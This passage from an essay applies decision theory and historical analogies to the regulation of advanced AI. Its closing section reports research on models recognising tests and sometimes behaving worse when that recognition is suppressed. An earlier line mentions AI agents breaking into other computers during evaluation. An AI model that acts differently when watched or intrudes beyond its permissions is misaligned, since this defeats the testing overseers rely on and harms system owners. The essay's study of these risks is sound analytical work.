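The supporter might do better to raise the harm threshold, so that only extinction or a permanent loss of self-government counts. Delayed medicines then no longer matter for consistency, and the licence passes easily unless it gives a few companies or a government lasting control of AI. A total ban by one country could still fail, because a reckless rival might cause the extinction the ban was meant to prevent. A worldwide ban avoids this problem, but enforcing it for decades might require surveillance that threatened self-government. A temporary worldwide ban has the best chance of passing.

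The result therefore depends heavily on what counts as a catastrophe, which the philosopher Neil Manson thinks Steel leaves too vague. In his review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Manson accepts that climate change counts as a catastrophe and a modest carbon tax does not, but he asks how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one in less clear cases. He also worries that Steel would count the same danger more than once. An AI developer would face two layers of caution if testers leaned towards false alarms and a regulator then applied a precautionary rule to their findings.

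Efficiency requires the regulator to look for something cheaper than a licence. Tests just before release would cost less and might be enough to show whether a model helps people make biological weapons. They would come too late for a system that breaks into other computers during evaluation, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. For loss of control, the cheapest effective rule may be one that also covers training and internal testing.

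This kind of judgement is difficult to turn into law. The philosopher Klein, who follows Steel, expects laws based on such a principle to be coarser than people would hope. A licensing law would need a threshold that companies can check, such as the amount of computing power they use for training. The law would then cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

### The caution in ordinary expected value

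A government may not need a special precautionary rule. In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Tomasik criticises the popular version of precaution, which assumes the worst until proven otherwise. Suppose one early study suggests pesticide A causes cancer and finds no such sign for pesticide B. A regulator who assumes the worst about both must restrict them equally, which ignores the only evidence available. Tomasik prefers to use rough probabilities, and is still cautious about technologies that could transform the world. If such a technology works, people can enjoy it for billions of years, so they lose little by delaying it.

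Expected value can favor caution partly because extra money is worth less to people as they get richer, an effect that also shaped Jones's results. If the +100 in the table represents higher incomes, and this effect halves their value, the entry should be +50. The break-even chance of danger then drops from 9.1% to 50/1,050, or 4.8%. This adjustment would not apply to extra years of life.

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, thinks people may reasonably be more cautious than this. In her theory, people can give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would justify. She suggests that the most cautious reasonable person cares about five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half. To represent roughly that attitude, one can raise the probability of the better outcome to the power of 2.5:

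Proceed: −1,000 + 1,100 × (1 − *p*)^2.5

This is above 0 only if the chance of danger is below about 3.7%. Buchak argues that people who choose for others should assume this degree of caution unless they know that the others feel differently. For example, a carpool driver needs the passengers' permission to drive with broken seatbelts, but not to make them late by fixing the seatbelts. Nobody knows how much risk future generations would accept, so on her view a government should use a limit close to 3.7% when its decision mostly affects them. She rejects maximin as unreasonable because it gives weight only to the worst outcome.

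The value of keeping options open can lower the limit further. Suppose the government allows a year of tests before it decides. The delay uses up a tenth of the benefit, and the tests catch half of all dangerous systems. Benign systems always pass, and the government launches whatever passes. Testing first is then worth

90(1 − *p*) − (½ × 1,000*p*) = 90 − 590*p*.

Testing first beats proceeding at once if *p* is above about 2%, and it beats permanent restraint if *p* is below about 15%. A government that followed maximin would reject the tests and choose permanent restraint, because a test that misses even one dangerous system in a million leaves the worst case at −1,000.

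Ordinary expected value still requires a probability. The philosopher Greg Bognar suggests treating all outcomes as equally likely when nobody has better information, and argues that this leads to the same choices as Gardiner's principle wherever that principle applies. In the table without the rival, this rule gives danger a 50% chance, so the government holds back. But if somebody divides "benign" into eleven kinds of good future, danger gets 1/12, or 8.3%, and the government proceeds. The answer again depends on how people list the states. Hansson calls this sort of false precision the tuxedo fallacy, because it treats decisions with unknown odds like bets in a casino, where the odds are known.

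A better approach is to use the range that people can defend and see how badly each option could turn out within it. For a chance of danger between 0.1% and 20%, the expected values are:

| | Danger 0.1% | Danger 20% | Largest shortfall from the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed now | 98.9 | −120 | 120 |
| Test for a year | 89.4 | −28 | 28 |
| Never proceed | 0 | 0 | 98.9 |

Testing first has the smallest maximum shortfall, so someone who applies minimax regret to the whole range would choose it. Tomasik's caveat about competition applies too, since a year's wait is less attractive if a careless rival would use it to get ahead. He would address that through agreements modelled on arms control. The tests also have to be informative. If they caught no dangerous systems, the maximum shortfall from testing would rise from 28 to 128, and never proceeding would have the smallest maximum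 shortfall.

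## Objections from decision theory

Under maximin, a government would reject a year of safety tests if they might miss one dangerous system in a million. Decision theorists have objected to results like this since the 1950s. Sunstein objects that strong precaution forbids every option, and Manson objects that it gives imaginary catastrophes as much weight as real ones. Both objections are much weaker if precaution applies only to credible catastrophes. Other objections apply even to that narrower rule.

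### Harsanyi's flight to Chicago

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, the economist Harsanyi (1975) describes a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job in the city and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago, which would require a flight because it starts the next day. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job and the worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires staying, however unlikely a crash is and however good the Chicago job would be. The same reasoning would rule out crossing a street, driving over a bridge or getting married.

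Harsanyi's diagnosis is that maximin violates *continuity*. Roughly, this is the requirement that even a terrible outcome should stop mattering to a decision once it is unlikely enough. Suppose the Chicago job is worth 100 more than the New York job and death is worth −1,000,000. Flying is then worthwhile if the chance *p* of a crash satisfies

100(1 − *p*) − 1,000,000*p* > 0,

which means a chance below about 1 in 10,000. Under maximin, no chance is low enough.

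The usual reply is that Rawls, whom Harsanyi was criticising, and Gardiner recommend maximin only under special conditions. The flight example fails at least two of them, because airlines' long safety records make the estimated chance of a crash well-founded, and the traveller cares a lot about getting the better job. Harsanyi's answer was that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but only when the option it favours has the highest expected value available, or close to it. If he is right, limiting maximin to the special conditions avoids the objection but makes maximin redundant.

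Harsanyi was a Bayesian, and his answer assumes that people can assign a probability to any uncertain event. For AI catastrophe, defensible estimates run from 0.1% to 20% and can lead to opposite decisions, so there may be no clear expected-value recommendation for maximin to duplicate. The Chicago example refutes maximin as a rule for everyday life but doesn't settle the case that premise 6 is about. The demand for continuity is harder to answer, because anyone who proposes a milder rule still has to say when a chance of catastrophe is small enough for benefits to count.

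### Peterson's impossibility theorems

A milder precautionary rule is to choose whichever option is less likely to end in catastrophe. In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Peterson (2006) argues that no rule of this kind is compatible with some modest requirements on rational choice. He calls an outcome fatal if it is so bad that people ought to avoid it even when risking it could bring enormous benefits. His theorems don't require numerical probabilities or an exact cut-off for fatal outcomes.

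The first theorem concerns a rule with two parts. If one option is less likely to be fatal, it is better, and if two options are equally likely to be fatal, they are equally good. Suppose a government has to choose between these policies:

| | 50 million deaths | Human extinction | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 2% | 1% | 97% |
| Policy B | 1% | 2% | 97% |

Policies A and B each have a 3% chance of a fatal outcome, so under the rule they are equally good. But B is more likely to lead to extinction, which is worse than 50 million deaths, and nearly everyone would agree that making the worse of two outcomes more likely makes a policy worse. A must therefore be better than B, which contradicts the rule.

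Supporters of precaution can avoid this objection by dropping the second part of the rule, because precaution does not require them to be indifferent between A and B.

The second theorem is harder to escape. A restatement by Peterson (2007), in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, uses headaches, fevers and deaths. Suppose a company can alter a drug in a way that changes its side effects:

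| | Headache | Fever | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original drug | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| Altered drug | 40% | 59.1% | 0.9% |

Altering the drug replaces many headaches with fevers, which are worse, but also prevents one death per thousand patients. Under Peterson's *Archimedean* condition, some reduction in the chance of death would exactly offset the extra fevers. If that reduction is one death per thousand, the two drugs are equally good. But under the precautionary rule, the altered drug must be strictly better because it is less likely to kill.

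Peterson's full proof uses two more conditions. *Dominance* means that one option is better than another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens, and better in some cases. *Total order* means that people can rank all their options without cycles. He considers these conditions more fundamental than precaution, so he concludes that precaution must be abandoned.

### Boyer-Kassem's criticisms

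Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, defends precaution by disputing Peterson's assumptions. His main target is the Archimedean condition, under which a change in the chance of death can balance a change in the chance of fever. Anyone who thinks people must avoid certain outcomes, even if that means giving up enormous benefits, already denies this. The conflict Peterson finds is therefore unsurprising, and a supporter of precaution can reject the condition.

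This is a good reply to the charge of incoherence, but it commits precaution's supporters to a very demanding view. If they reject every such trade-off, they must refuse any increase in the chance of catastrophe, however small the increase or large the benefit. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, finds this view too implausible to deserve serious discussion. He gives the example of AI research, which most people happily support because they hope for fewer traffic deaths and more accurate diagnoses, even though it plausibly makes an AI catastrophe more likely.

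Boyer-Kassem also objects that Peterson's version of precaution is based only on the most likely fatal outcome of each option. His example is a leaking nuclear power plant that can be repaired in two ways. To put numbers on it, suppose the plant has at most one hidden fault. The first repair kills the team if a particular fault is present, which has a 10% chance. The second kills them if any of eight other faults is present, each with a 4% chance, for a total of 32%. Because 4% is lower than 10%, the second repair is preferable under Peterson's formula, although it is more than three times as likely to kill the team.

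Stefánsson replies that the eight faults make no difference to the outcome of either repair, so an analyst should treat them as one possibility with a 32% chance. The formula then favours the first repair. He concedes that an example with several different fatal outcomes would still cause trouble, and limits his argument to choices with one possible catastrophe. He argues that a general principle is wrong if it gives bad advice in such simple cases.

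The remaining criticism is that Peterson assumes people can list the possible outcomes. Many supporters of precaution consider it most useful when people can't, as with CFCs and the ozone layer. If Boyer-Kassem is right, the theorems don't cover the most interesting cases. Stefánsson accepts this limit but answers that nobody has formulated a plausible and precise rule, cautious or otherwise, for people who know that their list is incomplete.

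### Ignoring small differences in risk

Steel objected to the Archimedean condition for a different reason. Suppose officials can sort outcomes only into "excellent", "good", "poor" and "catastrophic", and the evidence for them only into a few grades from strong to minimal. He thinks any exact answer they gave about how much extra chance of an excellent outcome would balance some extra chance of catastrophe would be arbitrary.

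Stefánsson assumes only that better prospects otherwise can at least make up for some increase in the chance of catastrophe, and shows that the two need not balance exactly. People can accept this even if they think the goods involved have no exact exchange rate. For example, someone may be unable to say how much pleasure is worth a given amount of freedom, but still agree that a life full of pleasure with little freedom is at least as good as one with hardly any pleasure and slightly more freedom.

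If supporters of precaution accept any trade-offs like this, they can't let every tiny increase in risk decide the matter. One solution is to ignore small differences between options. Suppose a government must reject a policy that is at least one percentage point more likely to cause a catastrophe than the alternative, but can weigh smaller differences against the benefits. It has four policies to choose from:

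| Policy | Chance of catastrophe | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0% | None |
| B | 2.4% | A cure for one major disease |
| C | 2.8% | Cures for two |
| D | 3.2% | Cures for three |

Suppose the government thinks each further cure is worth an extra 0.4 points of risk. It then prefers B to A, C to B and D to C. If its preferences are *transitive*, it must also prefer D to A. But the precautionary rule requires A, because D is 1.2 points riskier. Somebody who noticed this cycle could charge the government a small fee for each switch and bring it back to A.

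Beyond this, Stefánsson's proof needs little more than the assumption that small risks can be added until the total difference is large enough to trigger the rule. Supporters of precaution can hardly deny this, because otherwise the rule would never apply.

### Ignoring risks below a threshold

The other solution is to ignore any risk below a fixed threshold, which avoids the circle. A regulator might accept a chance of catastrophe of up to 1%, and reject anything riskier when a safer option is available. But suppose that twenty companies apply for licences to sell AI products, and each product has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The regulator can approve every one of them. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is

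1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2.0%,

so if the regulator considers all twenty as a single policy, it must reject them and approve none.

Stefánsson, who uses farm chemicals as his example, thinks a good rule shouldn't behave like this. Someone who would rather live in Boston than in Miami in every season should prefer to live there year-round. Exceptions can arise when the parts affect one another. A person may want a few drinks on any given evening and still prefer never drinking to drinking every night, because the harm from each evening depends on the others. The twenty AI products don't interact in this way, but the regulator still reaches opposite conclusions. A rule that ignores small differences in risk also has this problem, in addition to the problem of cycles.

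He accepts that this may not strictly be an inconsistency. The problem is mostly practical, because the regulator can't safely decide each application as it arrives and would have to consider at the outset every product anyone might ever submit. The philosopher Johanna Thoma has studied related problems for decisions spread over time. Many ordinary safety limits have the same weakness, but regulators can tighten those limits after an accident, which they couldn't do after human extinction.

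Both of Stefánsson's results assume that people can compare some likelihoods, but not that they can put numbers on them. Climate analysts, for instance, might be confident that reflecting sunlight away from the Earth would make a warming catastrophe less likely, but not know by how much. Stefánsson leaves aside complete ignorance, in which people can't compare likelihoods at all, so his results don't count against using precaution in that case.

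This exception barely supports the argument about AI. People who want outside tests or a pause believe these measures would make a catastrophe less likely. If they were completely ignorant of the likelihoods, they would have no basis for that belief, and premise 5, that holding back is tolerable, would be in doubt.

### Catastrophe first, benefits second

The philosophers Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches proposed a repair in 2021, and Steel later developed it with Bartha. Their rule is to compare the chances of catastrophe first and use ordinary benefits only to break ties. Philosophers call this a *lexical* rule because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters are the same.

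In the formal version, each option has two scores. The first is the expected value when a catastrophe counts as −1 and everything else as 0, which is just the chance of catastrophe with a minus sign. The second is the expected value of ordinary costs and benefits. An option is better if its first score is higher, or if the first scores are equal and its second score is higher. For example:

| Option | Chance of catastrophe | First score | Ordinary value |
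|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.0% | −0.030 | 500 |
| Q | 2.9% | −0.029 | 10 |
| R | 2.9% | −0.029 | 20 |

R is best, then Q, then P, and P stays last even if its ordinary value rises from 500 to 500 million.

The rule ranks all the options by their chance of catastrophe, so its preferences cannot form a cycle. It also cannot forbid every option on a fixed list, because at least one always has the lowest chance of catastrophe. Steel and Bartha (2023), in *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle*, extended the rule to cases with several possible catastrophes. If the catastrophes are equally bad and more than one could happen, people should minimise the expected number. If a catastrophe is "terminal", meaning that nothing after it makes any difference, they should minimise its probability. When the catastrophe is extinction, minimising its probability leads to the same choices as the rule Bostrom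 called "maxipok" in 2013. His 2026 calculations, which count only people alive now, lead to very different advice.

The lexical rule compares options first by their chance of catastrophe and considers other benefits only to break ties. It satisfies all the standard requirements of expected-value reasoning except continuity, which Harsanyi accused maximin of violating. In his example, under maximin, a New Yorker would have to turn down a better job in Chicago because the flight there might crash. The lexical rule would require the same of travellers who counted their own deaths as catastrophes. Its defenders therefore have to explain why no benefit should outweigh a tiny extra chance of catastrophe.

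Defenders of giving absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe argue largely on practical grounds. Officials facing a possible catastrophe may know too little to calculate expected values, but they still have to act, and a simple rule may serve them better than a calculation based on invented numbers. Stefánsson finds it very hard to believe that avoiding catastrophe really has absolute priority, though he accepts that officials who act as if it did may sometimes make better decisions.

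### Stefánsson's trilemma

Even as a rule of thumb, the repair needs a line between catastrophes and lesser harms. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, argues that every way of drawing the line has a bad result.

He begins with a government deciding whether to impose a lockdown during a pandemic. Suppose it counts 10,000 patients in intensive care as a catastrophe. All its health advisers agree that there will be at most 9,999 without a lockdown, and the government decides that the economic gain from staying open is worth it. Then another adviser, whom everyone considers the least reliable, arrives late and predicts 10,000. There is some chance that he is right. Under the lexical rule, no economic gain could now justify staying open, even though the new prediction is only one patient higher. Even if there were exactly 9,999 intensive-care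 beds, the difference would be one person without a bed, which is tragic for that person but not a national catastrophe.

The government could instead leave the line vague. Perhaps 9,999 patients are clearly not a catastrophe, 20,000 clearly are, and no single extra patient turns one into the other. But then a large enough economic gain should always justify one more patient, and the government can repeat this step until it reaches 20,000. There it must go back to its original policy because no gain can make up for a catastrophe, which completes a cycle like the one with the four policies and their cures.

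It might try to stop the cycle by saying that somewhere in the middle there is no fact about whether the next step is right. It would then have to decide what to do there. If it may choose either policy, cycles are possible again. If it may choose neither, and no others are available, it has no permitted option.

The second version of the trilemma is about probability. Before CERN switched on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, the German biochemist Otto Rössler warned that it might create a black hole and end humanity. CERN answered that many such collisions had already occurred in nature without harm. Stefánsson thinks that Rössler was almost certainly wrong, but that nobody could be 100% sure. Under the lexical rule, CERN should have abandoned the experiment, however useful, if his warning even slightly raised the decision-makers' estimate of the probability of extinction.

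CERN could have ignored any risk below, say, one in a billion. But if one scientist's warning had raised its estimate to just below that limit, and another's had then raised it to just above, this minute change would have made the experiment forbidden, however large its benefits. A vague limit leads back to cycles or to having no permitted option, by the same steps as in the lockdown case.

### How far extinction rescues the rule

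Stefánsson grants, for the sake of argument, that some catastrophes may be all-or-nothing. Extinction may differ in kind from near-extinction, whereas 10,000 patients differ from 9,999 only in degree. If so, a rule that gives absolute priority to avoiding extinction escapes the first version of the trilemma. He questions this in a footnote, because if extinction is bad on the grounds that it limits how many people will ever live, that harm also comes in degrees.

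The second version still applies even if extinction is all-or-nothing, because the chance of extinction comes in degrees. Suppose the chance of extinction this century is 1% under a worldwide ban on advanced AI and 1.000001% under a licensing system, and that licensing would lead to medicines that save a million lives a year. Licensing would then add a one in a hundred million chance of extinction, or 80 expected deaths among people alive today.

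The lexical rule requires the ban, however much good the medicines could do. Someone who gives enormous weight to future generations might agree, but ordinary expected-value reasoning could then justify the ban without a special rule.

The same rule would require licensing if the ban were riskier by one in a hundred million, perhaps because a reckless rival might evade it. The rule therefore favours whichever side can persuade officials that its policy is very slightly safer, even though forecasters can't establish differences that small. Benefits would also almost never count, because they matter only when the risks are exactly tied. Officials could treat two risks as tied when they can't tell them apart, but ignoring small differences in risk would bring back Stefánsson's original problem with cycles.

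The rule works best for choices where one option is clearly and substantially more likely to lead to extinction than another. A sudden, permanent AI takeover is perhaps close enough to all-or-nothing to treat the same way. Lesser AI disasters vary in severity. Saeri and colleagues set the threshold for a catastrophe at a million deaths, which is sensible for a survey, but it would be absurd to give absolute priority to preventing the millionth death and none to preventing the one before it. The same problem would arise with a pandemic started with AI's help and with a gradual loss of human influence, which can be partial and could become permanent at a point nobody knows.

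Stefánsson acknowledges that his examples are somewhat unrealistic, because real officials never get predictions accurate to a single patient. His trilemma is stronger evidence against treating the lexical rule as the true theory of precaution than against using it in an emergency.

### Stewart's extension to incomparable options

Peterson's two theorems relied on the assumption that people can compare all their options, and Boyer-Kassem thought the theorems would fail without it. He stood by his objections in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017), a reply to Peterson. In 2025 the philosopher Rush Stewart published versions of both theorems that don't need the assumption.

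Stewart allows for deep uncertainty by letting some events go unranked by likelihood. He allows for incommensurable values by asking only which options are *acceptable* in a given choice. For example, a career in art and a career in medicine may both be acceptable even if neither is better and they aren't equally good. Peterson's first theorem still holds after this change, even without the requirements of dominance and a complete ranking.

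For the second theorem, Stewart replaces the Archimedean condition with a much weaker assumption, that in at least one pair of options, the second is acceptable even though it is substantially more likely than the first to lead to a catastrophe. This directly contradicts the precautionary rule, under which such an option is never acceptable.

This makes the assumption very hard to deny, but it also makes the theorem less alarming. The remaining dispute is whether any benefit could ever make a substantially higher chance of catastrophe acceptable. People can consistently say no, but they would then have to refuse a cure for every disease if it substantially raised the chance of extinction. Most people would probably accept some trade-off of this kind, and a theorem can't determine how much added risk they should accept.

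Stewart also considers a way to combine trade-offs and precaution. It reverses the order of the lexical rule by weighing costs and benefits first:

1. Discard any option that would not have the highest expected value under any credible probability.
2. Among the rest, choose the option with the highest expected value when each is judged by the credible probability that is worst for it.

The earlier choice between proceeding, testing for a year and never proceeding illustrates this. Proceeding is best if the chance of danger is below about 2%, testing is best between 2% and 15%, and never proceeding is best above that. If the credible range is 0.1% to 20%, the first step rules out none of the three options. At 20%, proceeding is worth −120, testing −28 and never proceeding 0, so the government should never proceed.

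Suppose new evidence lowers the top of the range to 12%. The first step then eliminates never proceeding, because that option is no longer best anywhere in the range. At 12%, testing is worth about 19 and proceeding −32, so the government should test. In both cases, maximin would require the government never to proceed.

A rule that responds to evidence is a clear improvement, but in this example the result depends on the highest estimate a government accepts as credible. In 2023, a government would have had to rule out advanced AI permanently if it accepted the worried forecasters' 20%, but not if it rejected all figures above 12%.

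### Precaution as a standard of evidence

Peterson would keep precaution as a guide to what to believe about a danger, and leave the decision about what to do to ordinary decision theory. His example is a clinical trial in London in March 2006, in which six healthy volunteers received a new antibody, TGN1412, at almost the same time and became critically ill. Peterson thinks precaution as a rule for action would forbid most clinical trials, since nobody can discover all of a drug's effects without giving it to people. As a rule for belief, it would have led the researchers to expect a dangerous reaction until they had good evidence that the drug was safe. They could still have run the trial, but they would have waited to see how the first volunteer responded before giving the drug to the next.

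Peterson bases this standard on three principles. One is a preference for false alarms over missed dangers, and another, according to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, is a requirement to consider the views of all experts. For AI, this would mean considering both the forecasters who put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and those who put it at 0.12%.

Peterson rejects the reversed burden of proof in the Wingspread Statement. He argues that anyone who makes a claim must support it, and that people who already believe genetically modified food is safe shouldn't change their minds without a reason. This is hard to reconcile with his advice about the drug TGN1412, to believe that a new drug is dangerous until there is sound evidence that it is safe. Perhaps the difference is that nobody has a settled belief about a brand-new drug. If so, developers of an AI system with new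 abilities might face something close to a reversed burden of proof.

The safeguards Anthropic added to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 are a good example of precaution as a standard of evidence. The company guarded against a danger its tests had not ruled out, but still released the model.

Juzaszek (2025), in *Doxastic Precautionary Principle as Political Encroachment*, describes an apparent tension between precaution and the principle that laws should rest only on current scientific knowledge. There is a related difficulty when officials use cautious beliefs in an ordinary calculation. Suppose that withholding a safe model costs £1 billion and releasing a dangerous one costs £99 billion. On expected value alone, a regulator should withhold the model if the chance *p* that it is dangerous satisfies

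*p* × £99 billion > (1 − *p*) × £1 billion,

or *p* > 1%. The calculation already allows for 99 false alarms for every danger caught. If the regulator has also raised its estimate from 0.5% to 2% because missing a danger would be so costly, it has counted that cost twice.

Leaning towards false alarms doesn't always favour restraint either, since the regulator should be just as ready to believe in a reckless rival.

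Peterson's standard therefore doesn't make the worst case decisive, which was the purpose of premise 6. It can justify more testing, extra safeguards and a slower release, and his own theorems don't apply to it because it doesn't rank options. But a regulator who followed it could believe that an AI system might cause a catastrophe, weigh that against the expected benefits, and still approve the system.

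## Comparison with earlier hazardous technologies

Decision theory can show which cautious rules are consistent, but not how often caution has worked. Writers on AI often look to earlier technologies for that evidence. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear case. Critics of the comparison say that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, whereas private companies develop AI, which is general-purpose and hard to detect. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when it fails, since it helps to know that a successful nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI. Recombinant DNA, genetically modified crops and the gases that damaged the ozone layer resemble AI in other ways.

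### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some worried that ordinary laboratory bacteria might become new pathogens (Michigan Public, 2025). In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until an international conference could assess the hazards. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, this was the first voluntary moratorium in science, and everyone observed it.

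The conference met seven months later at Asilomar in California. Its organisers, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), admitted in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that they knew little about whether laboratory bacteria could survive outside, and even less about how foreign DNA would affect their survival. The participants let most of the work resume, with containment that matched the estimated risk. The main requirements for the safest experiments included a lab coat and a ban on eating in the laboratory. For the riskiest, researchers needed air locks, exit showers and microbes that could grow only in the laboratory. A few experiments had to wait, including work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and batches of more than ten litres that could make harmful products. The organisers wanted the rules to be strictest at the start and to change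 as evidence came in.

The evidence was reassuring. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, reports that scientists did hundreds of millions of experiments over the next thirty years without a documented hazard to public health. If each experiment had an independent chance *p* of causing a disaster, the chance of completing *n* experiments without one would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once *p* is above about 3/*n*, so for 100 million experiments the risk of each was probably below

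3 / 100,000,000, or 3 in 100 million.

That limit applies only to the kinds of experiment that people actually did. It doesn't cover deliberate attempts to make a pathogen more dangerous.

The fears that led to Asilomar proved unfounded for most recombinant DNA research, but the precautions caused little delay. The pause lasted months, and by 1982 American regulators had approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

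Berg doubts that the same approach would work for later controversies. He thinks it succeeded because the scientists doing the work raised the alarm themselves and agreed on a plan before opposition became entrenched. Economic interests now complicate many such disputes. Experience with AI supports him. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but the leading developers carried on.

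Asilomar also has critics who think it set a bad example. An essay that the Center for Genetics and Society republished for the 50th anniversary argues that letting scientists govern themselves protected their autonomy for a while but eventually led to distrust. Others complain that the participants ignored biological warfare. Berg answers that such uses were still far in the future and that the meeting had to deal with the experiments people were planning.

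### Nuclear power

People feared that reactors would release large amounts of radiation, leave waste that stayed dangerous for thousands of years and help more countries build bombs. To the founders of the global nuclear order, the future of nuclear energy looked as uncertain as AI's does to policymakers today, according to RWTH Aachen University's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. Physicists understood fission well, but they had no long record of reactor accidents. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, cite a 1975 American study of reactor safety, the Rasmussen report. It put the chance of an accident like the one that later happened at Three Mile Island at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 per reactor per year. For a country with 100 reactors, the average wait for such an accident would be between

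250 / 100 = 2.5 years

and

25,000 / 100 = 250 years.

Three Mile Island had its accident four years later.

Governments required nuclear plants to have licences, safety systems and regular inspections, and some stopped building reactors or closed the ones they had. The disasters at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 showed that the fear of a large radioactive release was justified. But the usual alternative was to burn coal or gas. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971, many times more than its accidents had caused. Caution therefore probably increased deaths where it led countries to burn coal instead.

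Hansen and Tickner blame the decline of American nuclear power mostly on costs. By September 1974, well before Three Mile Island, utilities had delayed 57 of their 191 planned or unfinished plants by a year or more, and fourteen months later they had deferred 122. Inflation had made borrowing expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than experts had expected. However, safety rules also made plants more expensive, so regulation was partly responsible for the rising costs.

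In 2021 the European Commission's research centre found that operators could prevent all of nuclear power's potentially harmful effects on health and the environment. The OECD observes that policy debates still often focus on the worst accident instead of the average risk. Premise 6 would encourage this focus because it bases the decision on the worst case.

### Genetically modified crops

Opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops feared that the crops would cause allergies and spread their new genes to wild plants. Taleb and colleagues feared the ruin of the food supply. When farmers started planting GM crops widely in the mid-1990s, scientists had data from short feeding trials but no long-term record, and they were collecting little new data. According to the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, the US Department of Agriculture spent $1.8 billion on biotechnology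 research between 1992 and 2002, about 1% of it on risks.

American regulators treated most GM crops much like other crops. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004, then introduced strict assessment and labelling, and its farmers still grow very few. The European Environment Agency counts five of its 34 case studies, including the one on GM crops, as examples of governments taking precautions.

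This difference gave scientists something close to an experiment. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences compared health records from North America, where people had eaten GM food for twenty years, with records from western Europe, where they had eaten little. It found no sign that the food had caused disease. It did find that weeds had evolved resistance to the herbicides that farmers used with some GM crops, and that this resistance had become a serious problem for agriculture.

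Europe's caution about GM food therefore seems to have prevented little harm, and it meant giving up benefits. In 2014 the economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies and found that GM crops had raised yields by 22% on average and cut pesticide use by 37%. Poorer countries may have lost more. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that a decade's delay to Golden Rice, which scientists had modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency, had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of life in India. Regulators and protesters weren't the only cause of the delay, because breeders also had technical trouble with the rice.

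### Ozone-depleting chemicals

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that sunlight would break up CFCs high in the atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. A thinner ozone layer would let in more ultraviolet light and cause more skin cancer. The chemical mechanism was well understood, but nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

Companies and governments took precautions against CFCs in stages. Johnson & Johnson stopped using them in its spray cans in 1977, and the United States banned them in most spray cans the next year but still allowed them in refrigerators and air conditioners. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the hole. They first agreed to halve production and later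 to end it.

Restricting ozone-depleting chemicals is the strongest of the four cases for acting early. A NASA team led by Paul Newman calculated in 2009 that, without the restrictions, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. People gave up little because chemical companies found substitutes. Some of these turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those as well.

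### The four cases beside AI

| | Recombinant DNA | Nuclear power | GM crops | CFCs | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can cause the harm? | Trained biologists | Plant operators | Seed companies and farmers | Manufacturers and users | A few developers, then anyone with a copy |
| Can people contain it in one place? | Mostly | Mostly, but fallout travels | No, pollen and seeds spread | No | Only while the model stays on guarded computers |
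| Can people recall it? | Not an escaped microbe that thrives | A reactor yes, fallout no | Partly | No, the gases last for decades | A hosted model yes, downloaded copies no |
| How fast does it change? | Over years | Over decades | Over years | Hardly at all | Over months |
| Do small trials reveal large-scale danger? | Often | For parts, not for rare accidents | For toxicity, less for ecology | No | Partly, but a model may recognise the trial |
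| Can outsiders verify compliance? | By visiting laboratories | Yes | Yes, with genetic tests | Yes, by measuring the air | For data centres, less for what they compute |
| Can it adapt to safeguards? | Microbes can evolve | No | Pests and weeds can | No | Yes, as can people who misuse it |

### A hazard that can recognise a test

A CFC molecule behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. Regulators of most hazards rely on this kind of consistency when they use trials to predict how a product will behave in use. Trials are weaker evidence for AI because models can often detect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result.

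In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues used 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, to measure how well models could tell the two apart. Given one of each, the best model they studied, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Later that year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had mentioned being in a test in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated set of tests. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to this recognition, the model sometimes behaved worse. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues were warning that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, so testers might miss dangerous capabilities.

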